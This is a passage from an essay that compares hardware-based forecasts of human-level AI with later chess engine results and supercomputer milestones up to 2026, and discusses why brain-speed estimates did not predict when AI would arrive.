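| Moravec (1998–1999) | 10^14 | 2020s | $1,000 | From none to two or three decades | 2020, 2040 or 2050 | Commercial robots improve step by step |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 2 × 10^16 | About 2020 | $1,000 | About ten years | 2029 | Learning the brain's methods from scans |
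| Kurzweil (2005) | 10^16 | About 2020 | $1,000 | About ten years | 2029 | Learning the brain's methods from scans |
| Legg (2009) | None given | Already sufficient, or nearly so | None | About 15 to 20 years from 2009 | 2025 most likely; 2028 on average | Finding algorithms that can replace the cortex |

These forecasts agree more than independent ones would. Vinge used Moravec's estimate by way of the workshop, Bostrom took it as his lower bound, and Kurzweil's 2005 book used it as one of several estimates. Bostrom also relied on Moravec's history of the 1-MIPS years to explain AI's past failures. An error in Moravec's retina calculation would affect most of the forecasts in the table.

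### Waiting for a price and waiting for an idea

The software lag in these forecasts can include two delays. The affordability lag is the time between the first brain-scale computer and one cheap enough for AI researchers or their customers to buy. The invention lag is the time it takes to work out how to program such a computer to be intelligent. Forecasters can calculate the affordability lag, but not the invention lag, from the price and the doubling time.

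Readers can easily mistake a forecast about the world's fastest supercomputer for one about commonplace computers. Al Fin (2009) soon made this mistake with Legg's forecast, writing in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* that Legg expected computers of 10^18 FLOP/s to be "commonplace" by 2020. Legg had been talking about the fastest supercomputer, and such machines would take many more years to become commonplace.

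Moravec argued for the affordability lag, explaining why AI had to wait for cheap computers. He also answered engineers who thought that chips would soon stop improving. Similar warnings had been wrong in the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres wide, because laboratories already had solutions that the industry had not yet needed.

He had less to say about the invention lag. His main evidence was that AI had revived in the 1990s, when the power available to a single program doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. Computers were reading text and recognizing speech, and he described these successes as old seeds that were finally sprouting. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years. The proof took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and would have taken almost five years on a 1-MIPS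 machine. Such cases support the view that some ideas could not succeed until hardware improved, but they give little reason to think that the ideas for human-level AI already existed.

Bostrom treated the affordability lag as a matter of funding and said it would last at most ten years. He argued that the invention lag would be short, but his number for it was a guess. Vinge expected software to be difficult but did not estimate the delay. Kurzweil gave the fullest argument for a specific invention lag, although it assumed that scientists could turn brain scans into working programs.

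The forecast date also depends on whether the delays overlap. Bostrom expected neuroscientists to make their discoveries while computers were getting faster, so on his account AI arrives once both the software and the hardware are ready. If the software is ready in 2012 and the hardware in 2018, AI is possible in 2018. But if researchers need the hardware before they can start the important experiments, the invention lag only begins in 2018. Moravec's remark about "AI around 2020" fits overlapping delays. His forty-year programme of robot development fits consecutive delays somewhat better, since each generation of robots would teach engineers how to build the next.

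### The hardware argument by premises

Shulman and Sandberg (2010) set out the argument they found in Moravec, Vinge and the mathematician Ray Solomonoff:

1. Computer hardware will keep improving exponentially, and within several decades inexpensive processing power will exceed that of the human brain.
2. If human-level processing power were inexpensive, people would probably develop the software for human-level AI within two decades.
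3. Therefore there will probably be human-level AI before 2060.

Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* gives a slower version of the argument, which assumes, for example, cheap hardware by 2040 and thirty years for the software. He found the hardware premise "pretty plausible". But people could have good hardware without knowing how to program it, and he noted that critics, including the philosopher David Chalmers and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, usually attacked the software premise.

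The best defence of the software premise is that the first program need not be efficient. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, it grows tenfold in five years and a hundredfold in ten. Engineers whose design needs a hundred times as much computing as a brain would therefore wait only ten years longer than engineers whose design was as efficient as the brain. Over twenty years, computing power per dollar grows about 10,000-fold, so the premise is the fairly modest claim that someone will find, within that time, a method that needs no more than 10,000 times as much computing as the brain.

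Researchers would also use the extra power to find that method. A trial that takes a year on a brain-scale computer would take less than four days on one a hundred times as fast, and cheaper computers would let more people run trials. Moravec compared this search with evolution, which had produced intelligence through small steps, each useful to the animal. He argued that engineers could take similar steps and "cheat by occasionally peeking at the biological answers". He estimated that information technology was repeating the evolution of nervous systems about 10 million times as fast, covering 400 million years of evolution in forty years.

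The size of the genome also suggests that the search is manageable. Moravec noted that an insect has a few hundred million bits of genetic information for about 100,000 neurons, enough to specify their connections one by one. A person has only a few billion bits for 100 billion neurons, a small fraction of a bit for each. Most of an adult human brain's structure must therefore come from general rules and learning, so programmers would not have to design it all by hand.

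Yudkowsky rejects the forecasts but accepts part of this defence. He argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that a good enough designer could build a mind that uses fewer operations per second than a human brain, because chips can do far more steps in sequence than slow neurons can. That makes it easier to believe that engineers can match evolution. But he thinks it is almost entirely unknown how much computing AI would need at any given level of knowledge, so the first successful design could fall well outside the range the defence assumes.

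The defence fails if no realistic amount of computing power can make up for missing ideas. McCarthy had said in 1976 that existing ideas might not be enough even with a billion times the computing power, and twenty years of growth provides only 10,000 times. Another reason for doubt is that whales and dolphins, as Bostrom observed, have much larger cortices than people but lack abstract language. He thought a few simple changes might explain the difference, since human brains evolved too quickly to have gained much detailed design. But someone building a machine would still have to find those changes.

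Wlodzislaw Duch, who studied computational intelligence, told Moravec that Japan's Fifth Generation project had emphasized how many logical inferences its machines could make per second, and "not much came out of it". He considered speed necessary but thought AI also needed the right structure and a great deal of common-sense knowledge. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, while he thought computers had been a hundred million times too weak. On that view, the Fifth Generation project had not tested what brain-scale hardware could do.

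Hanson's point about knowledge-limited problems also weakens the evidence from successful programs. Progress had tracked computer speed in chess, image analysis, and voice and handwriting recognition, but many AI researchers had avoided those subjects because they seemed to depend on speed, so success there is weak evidence about the problems they chose instead. Hanson asked whether faster computers would also speed up collecting the "terabytes" of knowledge that Moravec thought intelligence required. Moravec replied that bigger systems would need much more experimentation and data gathering, which he hoped commercial robots would provide.

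Sandberg wrote that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without "an equally radical intelligence improvement". Moravec could answer that most of this growth had not reached AI researchers, whose programs were still running at about 1 MIPS in 1990. That answer was harder to give by the end of 2009, because a personal computer with two high-end graphics cards could, according to Legg, reach about 10^13 FLOP/s when multiplying matrices. This is roughly the speed that *Mind Children* had given for the human brain.

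## 1957 to 2021: computer chess as a test of forecasts from machine speed

Chess gives a cleaner test of speed-based forecasts than human-level AI does. Players and programs have numerical ratings, people recorded how fast many of the machines ran, and a computer beat the world champion in May 1997. Several people had tried to predict how fast such a machine would have to be.

### How speed helps a chess program

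A chess program that uses minimax search looks ahead through a tree of possible moves, in which a move by either player is one ply. At its depth limit, it scores each position on such things as the pieces each side has left. It then works backwards, assuming that it will pick the highest score on its own turns and that the opponent will pick the lowest on theirs. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four plies ahead means scoring about 1.5 million positions, and six plies means about 1.8 billion.

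Better methods let a program examine far fewer positions. With alpha-beta pruning, the program drops a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it, and can look about twice as far ahead for the same work. With pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by about six, according to the computer scientist Kenneth Regan in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. With quiescence search, the program follows exchanges of pieces beyond the depth limit until the position settles. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that won in 1997, described an early measurement in which quiescence search was worth four extra plies (*IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, 1999). Quiescence search usually requires examining two to four times as many positions, whereas searching four more plies can require a thousand times as many. By those figures, adding quiescence search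 helped as much as using a machine several hundred times as fast. Chess 4.5, a leading program of the 1970s, already used both methods, so later forecasts from machine speed assumed them.

### Forecasts before 1997

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years unless the rules barred it from competing. He based this on existing programs and the pace of research, in remarks quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Computers still played like beginners in 1966, according to *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995).

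David Levy, an international master, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* records that he won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, which ran on a Cyber 176 mainframe. In 1989 the computer Deep Thought beat him in all four of their games.

By the late 1970s, forecasters had some evidence of how much faster hardware improved play. Chess 4.5 played more than 200 rating points better on a Cyber 176 than on its regular machine, which was ten times slower. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them. Monroe Newborn, who wrote several books on computer chess, suggested as a rule that each doubling of speed adds 100 points.

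Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories ran the best-known experiments, using Belle, a computer with special chess circuits. He made it play 20-game matches against a copy of itself that looked one ply further ahead. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, a gap of about 240 rating points. In a larger set of matches, he paired versions searching from four to nine plies. Hsu and colleagues summarize his results as a gain of about 200 points per ply up to eight plies, with much smaller gains beyond that.

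The gains did not shrink when faster machines arrived. Deep Thought and Hitech both played much better than Belle's results predicted for machines of their speed. Hsu and colleagues were unsure why, but suggested that Belle's design was not suited to deeper searches and that newer programs were more selective about which lines to follow. If so, Thompson's results partly reflected the limits of one program, and better software had restored the benefit of faster hardware.

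*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that the Deep Blue team expected to gain 200 rating points for each tenfold increase in speed. This rule was more cautious than Newborn's. The table applies each rule to Belle, which reached master level, a rating of about 2200, in 1982. Belle's successors had to gain about 600 points to match the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who was rated about 2800 in 1997.

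| Rule | Points per doubling | Speed-up needed for 600 points | Date, if speed doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn: 100 points per doubling | 100 | 64 times | 1991 |
| Belle: 200 points per ply, at six times the work | About 77 | 216 times | About 1994 |
| Deep Blue team: 200 points per tenfold speed | About 60 | 1,000 times | 1997 |

The third rule gives the right year, but it was published only in 1995, when the team was already building Deep Blue. The predicted dates also depend on how fast hardware is assumed to improve, and they run from 1994 to 2002 if speed doubles every two years. Even so, someone who trusted any of these rules in 1982 would have been wrong by at most six years, compared with thirty for Simon.

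Thompson recalled in 2005 that his rough calculations had put world-class play at a search depth of 12 or 13 plies. Deep Blue's three-minute searches averaged 12.2 plies, not counting the lines it followed further. His estimate was very good if he remembered it correctly, but he was speaking eight years after the match.

The Deep Blue team also forecast the speed a machine would need to match Kasparov, but not when one would reach it. Deep Thought lost to him in 1989 while searching 700,000 positions a second. Its rating was about 350 points below his, and the team added 200 to the gap because Kasparov had studied its games. They estimated that closing the 550 points would take a search about three plies deeper. Each ply takes about six times the speed, so the machine would have to be 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times faster, searching about 150 million positions a second. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001)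 report in *Deep Blue* that the 1996 version searched 50 to 100 million positions a second and the 1997 version averaged 126 million in its longer searches. Kasparov beat the 1996 version 4–2 and lost to the 1997 version 3½–2½.

Experts had disagreed about how far deeper search could take chess programs. According to Regan, Hans Berliner and colleagues, the makers of Hitech, concluded in a 1990 paper that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. The Deep Thought team wrote the same year that searching 14 or 15 plies would give a rating of 3400, far above any human player's. Deep Blue's results fell between the two predictions.

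The designers credited chess knowledge as well as speed. After the 1996 defeat, they decided that the machine's search was good enough and spent most of their time on its evaluation function, the part that scores positions. They raised the number of features it could recognize from about 6,400 to more than 8,000, and more than doubled the number of chips. Hsu wrote that more software work could have made the machine two to four times faster, but they used the time to add chess knowledge. The two matches, at six games each, were too short to show which change mattered. Regan used the machine's moves to estimate its playing strength at 2915 in 1996 and 2850 in 1997, both with a margin of about 200 points.

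### Deep Blue as a measure of the brain

Moravec used Deep Blue's win to support his estimate, calculated from the retina, that the brain's power is equivalent to 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). He took Deep Blue's speed as 200 million positions a second and assumed that an ordinary computer needs 16,000 instructions for each position. This gives 3.2 × 10^12 instructions a second, or about 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to "the strange problems of chess" with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, in which case a machine with a thirtieth of the brain's power should play about as well as Kasparov.

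The conversion to MIPS was uncertain. Hsu later estimated that each position took the equivalent of up to 40,000 instructions, which would make Deep Blue equivalent to as much as 8 million MIPS. In 1995 he and his colleagues had assumed only 2,000 to 3,000 for an earlier version of the chip, which would make it about 500,000 MIPS. The estimates from Deep Blue's designers therefore range from about 1/200 to 1/12 of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec had no separate measurement of how efficiently people play chess, so he could have explained any of these fractions in the same way.

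In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke tested how much the result depended on the program. He simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, a free chess engine, and either slowed-down copies of itself or older engines. He limited how many positions Stockfish could examine in each game, then used old speed tests to work out which computers could examine that many. Stockfish's rating fell below Kasparov's level, 2850, at 68 MIPS. A 486 personal computer sold in 1994 ran at about 70 MIPS.

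A speed of 68 MIPS is about 44,000 times less than Moravec's figure for Deep Blue and about 1.5 million times less than his estimate for the brain. If Stockfish 8 had beaten Kasparov on a 68-MIPS computer in 1997, Moravec would have had to conclude that Kasparov's brain played chess with an efficiency of one part in 1.5 million. If he had kept his efficiency figure of one-thirtieth, he would have concluded that the whole brain was worth about 2,000 MIPS, only twice his figure for a single retina. The agreement between Deep Blue's speed and his brain estimate therefore depended on the algorithms of 1997.

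Moravec could accept the lower efficiency. He wrote that people are weak at tasks that did not matter for survival, and estimated their ability at general-purpose calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS. Chess may be more like arithmetic than like seeing, in which case it does not support the retina calculation, because a computer can beat people at arithmetic with almost no computing power.

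The figure of 68 MIPS has weaknesses. Hippke put the error in his computing estimates at about 20%, and certainly below 50%, which hardly matters against a factor of 44,000. More seriously, he kept memory constant, which he acknowledged may be unrealistic for very old machines. He also rated the slowed-down program through games against other programs, not against people. Part of the factor of 44,000 reflects how much computing Deep Blue used, not how far chess programs in general have improved since. When Hippke compared Stockfish with the leading personal-computer programs of each period, he found an advantage of at most two to three orders of magnitude, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

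His results partly support McCarthy's view that existing computers were fast enough if people knew how to program them. By Moravec's account, a typical AI program had about 30 MIPS in 1994, so an ordinary researcher's machine was nearly fast enough for champion-level chess. But modern methods had a smaller advantage on the slower personal computers of the 1980s. Hippke doubted that future programs would improve much on such machines, since "you can't do very much, no matter what algorithm you have".

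### Old programs on new machines

Running a new program on an old computer measures only one side of the progress. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, AI researcher Paul Christiano (2021) offered prizes of up to $10,000 for an experiment that would measure both. He wanted to separate the gains from better software, bigger computers, and software that suits bigger computers. He proposed two matches. One would reduce the new program's computing until it only just beat the old program running on its original hardware. The other would increase the old program's computing until it could beat the new program running on modern hardware. The first match measures improvement at the task the old programmers were working on, while the second also includes the advantage of designing a program for a fast machine.

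Hippke tried the second match in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021). He began with Rebel 6, from a series of programs that was among the strongest of the 1980s and 1990s. A recent Stockfish beat it in all 1,000 games, which showed that Rebel was worse but not by how much. He then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Version 3 needed 32 times as much computing to play as well as version 13. Over the same years, a good processor costing less than $1,000 became about eight times as fast for this purpose.

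A factor of 32 is five doublings and a factor of eight is three, so software contributed five of the eight doublings between the two dates. Hippke also calculated the shares in rating points. Version 3 gained 189 points when given eight times the computing. The total improvement was 379 points on a list that compares many engines, and 631 when Stockfish played its own earlier versions, a method that exaggerates differences. Hardware therefore accounts for 30% to 50% of the improvement and algorithms for 50% to 70%. He tested only games of 30 seconds or less, though he expected longer games to give similar results.

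Regan describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. In 2014, a then-current program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware fifty times as fast.

Later in 2021, Christiano used Hippke's measurements to compare software and hardware progress at the 1995 level of performance instead. He compared Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won that year's computer world championship. With modern software, a team could have won the title using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing. With modern hardware, it could have won while spending far less than a thousandth of what the winner spent on computing. By this measure, hardware had contributed more. But he thought software looked much more important for reaching the 2015 level, because the old programs could hardly reach it even with more computing.

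The answer reverses because each doubling of speed adds fewer points as a program gets stronger, so the same software improvement is equivalent to a larger increase in hardware speed in strong play than in weak play. In a comment on Christiano's post, Hippke gave approximate gains of 300 points per doubling for a program with very little computing, about 70 for engines in normal use, and about 30 after some ten doublings. Suppose programmers find an improvement worth 200 points at every speed. To gain as much from hardware alone, a machine would have to be 1.6 times as fast at 300 points per doubling, about seven times as fast at 70, and about 100 times as fast at 30.

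So an estimate of how many hardware doublings better algorithms were worth means little without the level of performance at which it was measured. Chess forecasters in the 1980s were asking about a level that existing methods could still reach with more speed. Their forecasts would have failed if the world champion had been rated 3500.

### What the historical trend can show

Thompson and colleagues (the first author is Neil Thompson of MIT, not Belle's builder) looked for the contribution of computing power in the historical record. They studied chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For chess, they collected programs from 1957 to 2019 and compared each one's rating with the number of positions it searched per second. Until 2006 they relied on games against people, and after that on computer championships. The straight line that best fitted their 31 programs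 was

Elo = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second).

A tenfold increase in speed therefore goes with 242 more rating points. The line accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings, which leaves 12% for everything else, including algorithmic improvement independent of computing power.

It does not follow that faster hardware caused 88% of the progress. Programs improved over the same sixty years, and the equation has no separate term for them. Suppose that each tenfold increase in speed really adds *a* points, and that better software adds *b* points a year on any machine. In their data, speed grew by a factor of 10^0.14, or 38%, a year, and ratings rose by 37.6 points a year. The trend then requires only that

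0.14*a* + *b* = 37.6.

Software added about 4 points a year if *a* is 242, or about 24 if *a* is 100. Both pairs of numbers produce the same long-term trend, so only programs that ran on unusually fast or slow machines for their date can help tell them apart. There are few of these, because the date alone accounts for 88% of the variation in speed.

The study measures computing power by positions searched per second, which adds to the problem. A programmer who finds a quicker way to generate legal moves can search more positions per second on the same computer, and the study would count that software improvement as more computing power.

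Thompson and colleagues recognized part of this difficulty, noting in their conclusion that their figures for computing power implicitly include the algorithm changes needed to use it. They argued that computing power had still caused much of the progress, because engineers had tested its effects directly and organizations had paid heavily for more of it. In an appendix, they compared changes in speed with changes in ratings, which removes the shared trend. For chess, the gain fell to 93 points per tenfold increase in speed, with a standard error of 55, so the data do not clearly rule out a gain of zero. Changes in speed accounted for only 3% of the variation. This is a harsh test, since programmers may take years to make good use of a new machine, and comparing changes magnifies any errors in the data. Still, it shows how much of the original 88% came from speed and ratings both rising over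 time.

The ratings kept by the Swedish Chess Computer Association show the same problem on a smaller scale. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found steady improvement in these ratings from 1984 to 2018, except for a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of normal progress. The association had moved some programs to faster computers just as a much stronger program, Rybka 3, joined the list, so its ratings alone can't separate the two effects. Other rating lists that kept their hardware the same also recorded a large jump, so both changes probably contributed.

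Experiments that changed only the machine are better evidence. Chess 4.5 gained more than 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed, and Belle's results imply a gain of about 250. Both are close to 242 points, which suggests that hardware drove much of the progress up to Deep Blue. After that, software probably became more important. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the computers used for chess peaked in 1996 and 1997 and then fell, while ratings continued to rise.

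### Programs that needed modern machines to develop

Hippke's 486 could have run a champion-level program in 1994, but programmers of the time might not have been able to write one. Regan notes that developers now set the weights in their evaluation functions through massive testing, which requires a lot of computing. An improvement worth 5 rating points raises a program's expected score from 50% to only about 50.7%. Detecting it reliably takes about 19,000 games if none are draws. At a minute a game, one modern computer can play them in two weeks. A 486 was about 1,400 times slower than Hippke's modern reference computer and would need about 50 years to search the same number of positions. Developers could have used many computers or played shallower games, but they would still have tested far fewer ideas.

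Christiano wanted to exclude any knowledge that developers had obtained with more computing than the makers of the old program could have afforded. Such knowledge includes tables of solved endgames and rules learned from very large numbers of games. He chose Stockfish 8 for his comparison with Fritz partly because versions from 12 onwards use a neural network to score positions. Stockfish 13 has such a network, so some of the 32-fold software gain in the comparison between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 came from computing that developers used before the match.

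## 2005 to 2026: machines pass the brain estimates

In 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L, a supercomputer at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, became the first machine to pass Moravec's later estimate of the brain's speed, 10^14 operations a second. Bostrom noted that October, in a postscript to his own forecast, that it performed 2.6 × 10^14. He had expected a machine to pass 10^14 between 2004 and 2008. By 2018 other supercomputers had passed the remaining estimates in the main forecasts, up to Bostrom's upper figure of 10^17.

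### The crossings

A machine's speed in FLOP/s depends on how many bits it uses for each number. TOP500 (2026) ranks supercomputers by how quickly they solve a large set of linear equations, by convention with 64-bit numbers. AI chips get much of their speed from using shorter numbers, of 16, 8 or even 4 bits.

The supercomputer speeds in the table are 64-bit results from that test. The others are manufacturers' theoretical maximums, which real programs rarely reach. They cover only floating-point arithmetic and exclude the extra speed some makers advertise for skipping zeros. The table leaves out Cerebras's processors, which are about the size of a dinner plate.

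| Brain estimate, operations per second | First supercomputer (64-bit) | First single chip | First machine costing about $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (Moravec, 1988) | 2002: Earth Simulator, 3.6 × 10^13 | 2016: Nvidia P100, 1.1 × 10^13, 32-bit | 2017: PC with a $399 AMD Vega 56, 1.05 × 10^13, 32-bit |
| 10^14 (Moravec, 1998; Bostrom's lower figure) | 2005: Blue Gene/L, 2.6 × 10^14 | 2017: Nvidia V100, 1.25 × 10^14, 16-bit | 2020 to 2023: PC with a $600 to $700 Nvidia card, 1.2 × 10^14, 16-bit |
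| 10^15 (Carlsmith: more likely than not enough) | 2008: Roadrunner, 1.03 × 10^15 | 2022: Nvidia H100, 2 × 10^15, 8-bit | Not reached; a $999 Nvidia RTX 5080 (2025) has 9 × 10^14, 4-bit |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil, 2005) | 2011: K computer, 1.05 × 10^16 | 2025: Nvidia Blackwell Ultra, 1.5 × 10^16, 4-bit | Not reached |
| 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil, 1999) | 2013: Tianhe-2, 3.4 × 10^16 | 2026: Nvidia Rubin, 3.5 × 10^16 as announced, 4-bit | Not reached |
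| 10^17 (Bostrom's upper figure) | 2018: Summit, 1.2 × 10^17 | Not reached | Not reached |
| 2 × 10^19 (detailed simulation of neurons) | Not reached; LineShine (2026) has 2.2 × 10^18 | Not reached | Not reached |

Moravec's hardware forecasts were good, though the older ones were too cautious. In *Mind Children*, he predicted 10^13 operations a second in $10 million supercomputers before 2010 and in $1,000 personal computers by 2030. Virginia Tech built a machine of that speed in 2003 for about $5.2 million, and personal computers reached that speed in 2017, though with 32-bit numbers. His 1998 forecast of 10^14 operations a second in cheap machines during the 2020s also came true, if 16-bit numbers count.

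Kurzweil's forecast did not come true. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) he expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations a second by about 2023, and a talk published as Edge's *THE SINGULARITY* gives the same speed and price in "about twenty years". In 2023 a PC costing about $1,000 could include a $599 Nvidia RTX 4070. The card performs 2.9 × 10^13 operations a second with 32-bit numbers, 1.2 × 10^14 with 16-bit and 2.3 × 10^14 with 8-bit, so his forecast was too high by a factor of between 90 and 700. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, even the smaller gap would take about 13 years to close. The same PC meets Moravec's forecast, mainly because his brain estimate is 200 times lower than Kurzweil's.

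The choice of test can matter more than the choice of chip. El Capitan, which led the supercomputer list until June 2026, performs 1.74 × 10^18 operations a second on the standard test, according to Ferreira's *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally*. It reaches 1.67 × 10^19 on a test that allows shorter numbers, but only 1.74 × 10^16 on one that makes heavy use of memory. So it is well above Bostrom's upper estimate on the first two tests and below it on the third. The test with shorter numbers may be the fairer comparison, since Bostrom assumed that each signal between neurons carries only about 5 bits.

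Memory is a bigger problem for the cheap machines. Bostrom thought enough memory would be no harder to provide than enough speed, because computers had usually come with about one byte for each operation per second. He used a figure of 5 × 10^14 synapses and thought one byte for each was a reasonable guess, which comes to 500 terabytes. A Blackwell Ultra chip has 288 gigabytes, about 1/1,700 of that. Even if a more efficient program cut the requirement tenfold, as he considered likely, the chip would have less than a hundredth of the memory it needed.

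The TOP500 list also omits most of the computers that AI companies use. In 2024 Meta announced two clusters, each with 24,576 H100 chips and a theoretical peak of 2.4 × 10^19 16-bit operations a second. That exceeds every estimate in the table.

### AI at the first crossings

After noting that Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's figure, Bostrom wrote that general AI seemed to have had no dramatic breakthrough in recent years. He was more encouraged by neuroscience. A separate estimate based on the early stages of hearing, which neuroscientists understood quite well, had also come to 10^14 operations a second for the whole brain. In March 2008, a few months before Roadrunner passed 10^15, he added that researchers had become somewhat more interested in general AI, but that he still knew of no major breakthrough.

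Narrower programs were doing well. Three weeks before Bostrom's 2005 postscript, a Stanford car called Stanley, which carried a few ordinary computers, had won a US government prize by driving itself 132 miles across the Mojave Desert. But nobody had used a machine like Blue Gene/L to produce anything resembling a person's general ability, or had a program that needed only such a machine to do so.

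Some researchers still expected much of the progress to come from faster computers. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, treated it as a trivial prediction that computers would become a thousand times faster every decade. He thought this would make many hard tasks easy even without fundamentally new algorithms, but he asked whether theory and practical software would keep up. Hardware improved more slowly than he predicted. The fastest listed supercomputer became about 8,500 times faster between October 2005 and June 2026, while his rate implies more than a million. Its speed doubled every 19 months on average, close to the slower of the two rates Bostrom had used, but the last doubling took four years.

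### Why human-level AI did not follow

Nothing close to human-level AI appeared for well over a decade after 2005, whether or not the systems of 2026 count as human-level. Defenders of the hardware forecasts could answer that AI researchers did not own Blue Gene/L. Bostrom had allowed up to ten years for them to get machines that powerful, and it took slightly longer, with a single chip reaching 10^14 operations per second in 2017. If lack of access was the obstacle, AI should have improved sharply as such chips reached ordinary laboratories, and it did improve a great deal in those years.

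But McCarthy's 1976 objection to Moravec, that a slow computer with the right program still gets the right answer, applies here too. A good desktop computer in 2005 performed about 10^10 operations a second, so by Moravec's estimate it would have needed just under three hours to do what a brain does in one second. Anyone who knew how to write a human-level program could still have run it on that computer and shown that it worked, though slowly.

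Limited access to hardware can still explain why nobody knew how to build human-level AI. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) describes AI research as partly a search for better algorithms, which faster hardware speeds up by letting researchers test more candidates. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) adds that an idea may succeed because it suits the available machines and software, even if other ideas are better. Researchers may therefore have had good ideas that performed poorly on the computers available to them. If so, the shortage of hardware caused the shortage of algorithms, and the date when one expensive machine passed 10^14 operations per second was never very important.

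The brain estimates may also have been too low. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom discussed the Blue Brain project in Switzerland, which had begun that year to simulate a column of 10,000 cortical neurons in detail on a computer performing 2.28 × 10^13 operations a second. He calculated that simulating a whole brain this way would take about 2 × 10^19 operations a second, 200 times his upper estimate. But the project's computer performed about 2.3 billion operations a second for each neuron, so simulating the 10^11 neurons he had assumed in his paper would take about 2 × 10^20, ten times more than he calculated.

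Language models are evidence that human-level AI doesn't need that much computing power. If it did, systems that run on far less should remain far below human ability. A language model does roughly two operations per parameter (a number adjusted in training) for each token, or piece of a word, that it writes. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At 50 tokens a second, much faster than anyone talks, it needs about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, less than half of Moravec's 1998 estimate. It was not human-level, but it could write working programs and pass university-level examinations. It also did not control a body, and Moravec had based his figure on vision, so the comparison covers only part of what a brain does.

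A more promising explanation is that the forecasts left out training. Bostrom wanted a machine to learn as a child does, but he added no years for that learning. A computer that only matches the brain's speed and learns no more efficiently than a person would need about two decades to reach an adult's abilities, and its designers would need many attempts. If this explanation is right, the computers of 2005 should have been fast enough to run a much later system but far too slow to train it.

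Llama 3.1 fits that description. Blue Gene/L had about 32 terabytes of memory, and the model needs less than one. At full speed the machine could have produced about 320 tokens a second, six times the rate in the example above. Delays in moving data between its processors would have reduced that, perhaps severely. But Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the model, which would have taken Blue Gene/L about 4,600 years. The first column of the table is therefore weak evidence of when anyone could have built such a system.

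That calculation holds the training method constant. People learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model reads, so a better method might have needed much less computation. Legg's explanation at the end of 2009, that the right algorithms were missing, could therefore still be right. Chalmers (2010) agreed in *The Singularity*, writing that the history of AI suggested software was the biggest bottleneck. He thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so hardware trends were a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. He would have been surprised to see it within three decades, but gave it a better than even chance before 2100.

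Progress toward human-level AI partly had to wait for better algorithms. The neural network design behind Llama 3.1 dates from 2017. But better algorithms alone would not have been enough, because a laboratory given the full design of Llama 3.1 in 2005 could not have trained it on the machines of the time. It might have trained a much smaller model, which would have been remarkable then but far from human-level AI.

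### Lanier, Allen and Greaves, and Kurzweil's replies

Before any machine passed Moravec's estimate of 10^14, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in *One Half a Manifesto* (Edge, 2000) that faster hardware does not bring better software. He described a "reverse Moore's Law", by which programs grow slower and more bloated as machines improve. His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop, which had taken an hour ten years earlier and now ran all night on a far faster laptop.

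Lanier gave several causes. Many problems take more than twice as long to solve when they become twice as large. Parts of a computer improve at different rates, and his disks had grown faster than the connections that read them. Large programs also fill up with old code that fits badly with the new, and programmers in a hurry make this worse. Most of all, software is brittle and "breaks before it bends". He doubted that Moore's law could overcome these problems without intellectual achievements that nobody could foresee.

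In *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, his reply to Lanier on Edge, Kurzweil compared the prices of speech recognition software. In 1985, $5,000 bought a program with a 1,000-word vocabulary that could not follow continuous speech and needed three hours of training. By 2001, a much better program cost $50. The software had improved, but the newer program also ran on a far faster computer, so better programming may account for only part of the gain. Lanier had already conceded that speech recognition was getting better.

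His complaints apply best to programs that people write line by line. He also considered a neural network that keeps growing as hardware improves until it can rewrite its own operating system. He was sceptical because, in every example he knew, the parts of a system that change fast cannot change very much. His example was germs, which adapt quickly to new drugs but do not quickly evolve into owls. This was his weakest prediction, since very large neural networks now write and repair software, and they cope with misspelled or incomplete instructions that would have stopped an ordinary program of 2000. These networks also depended on some of the unforeseen achievements he had called for.

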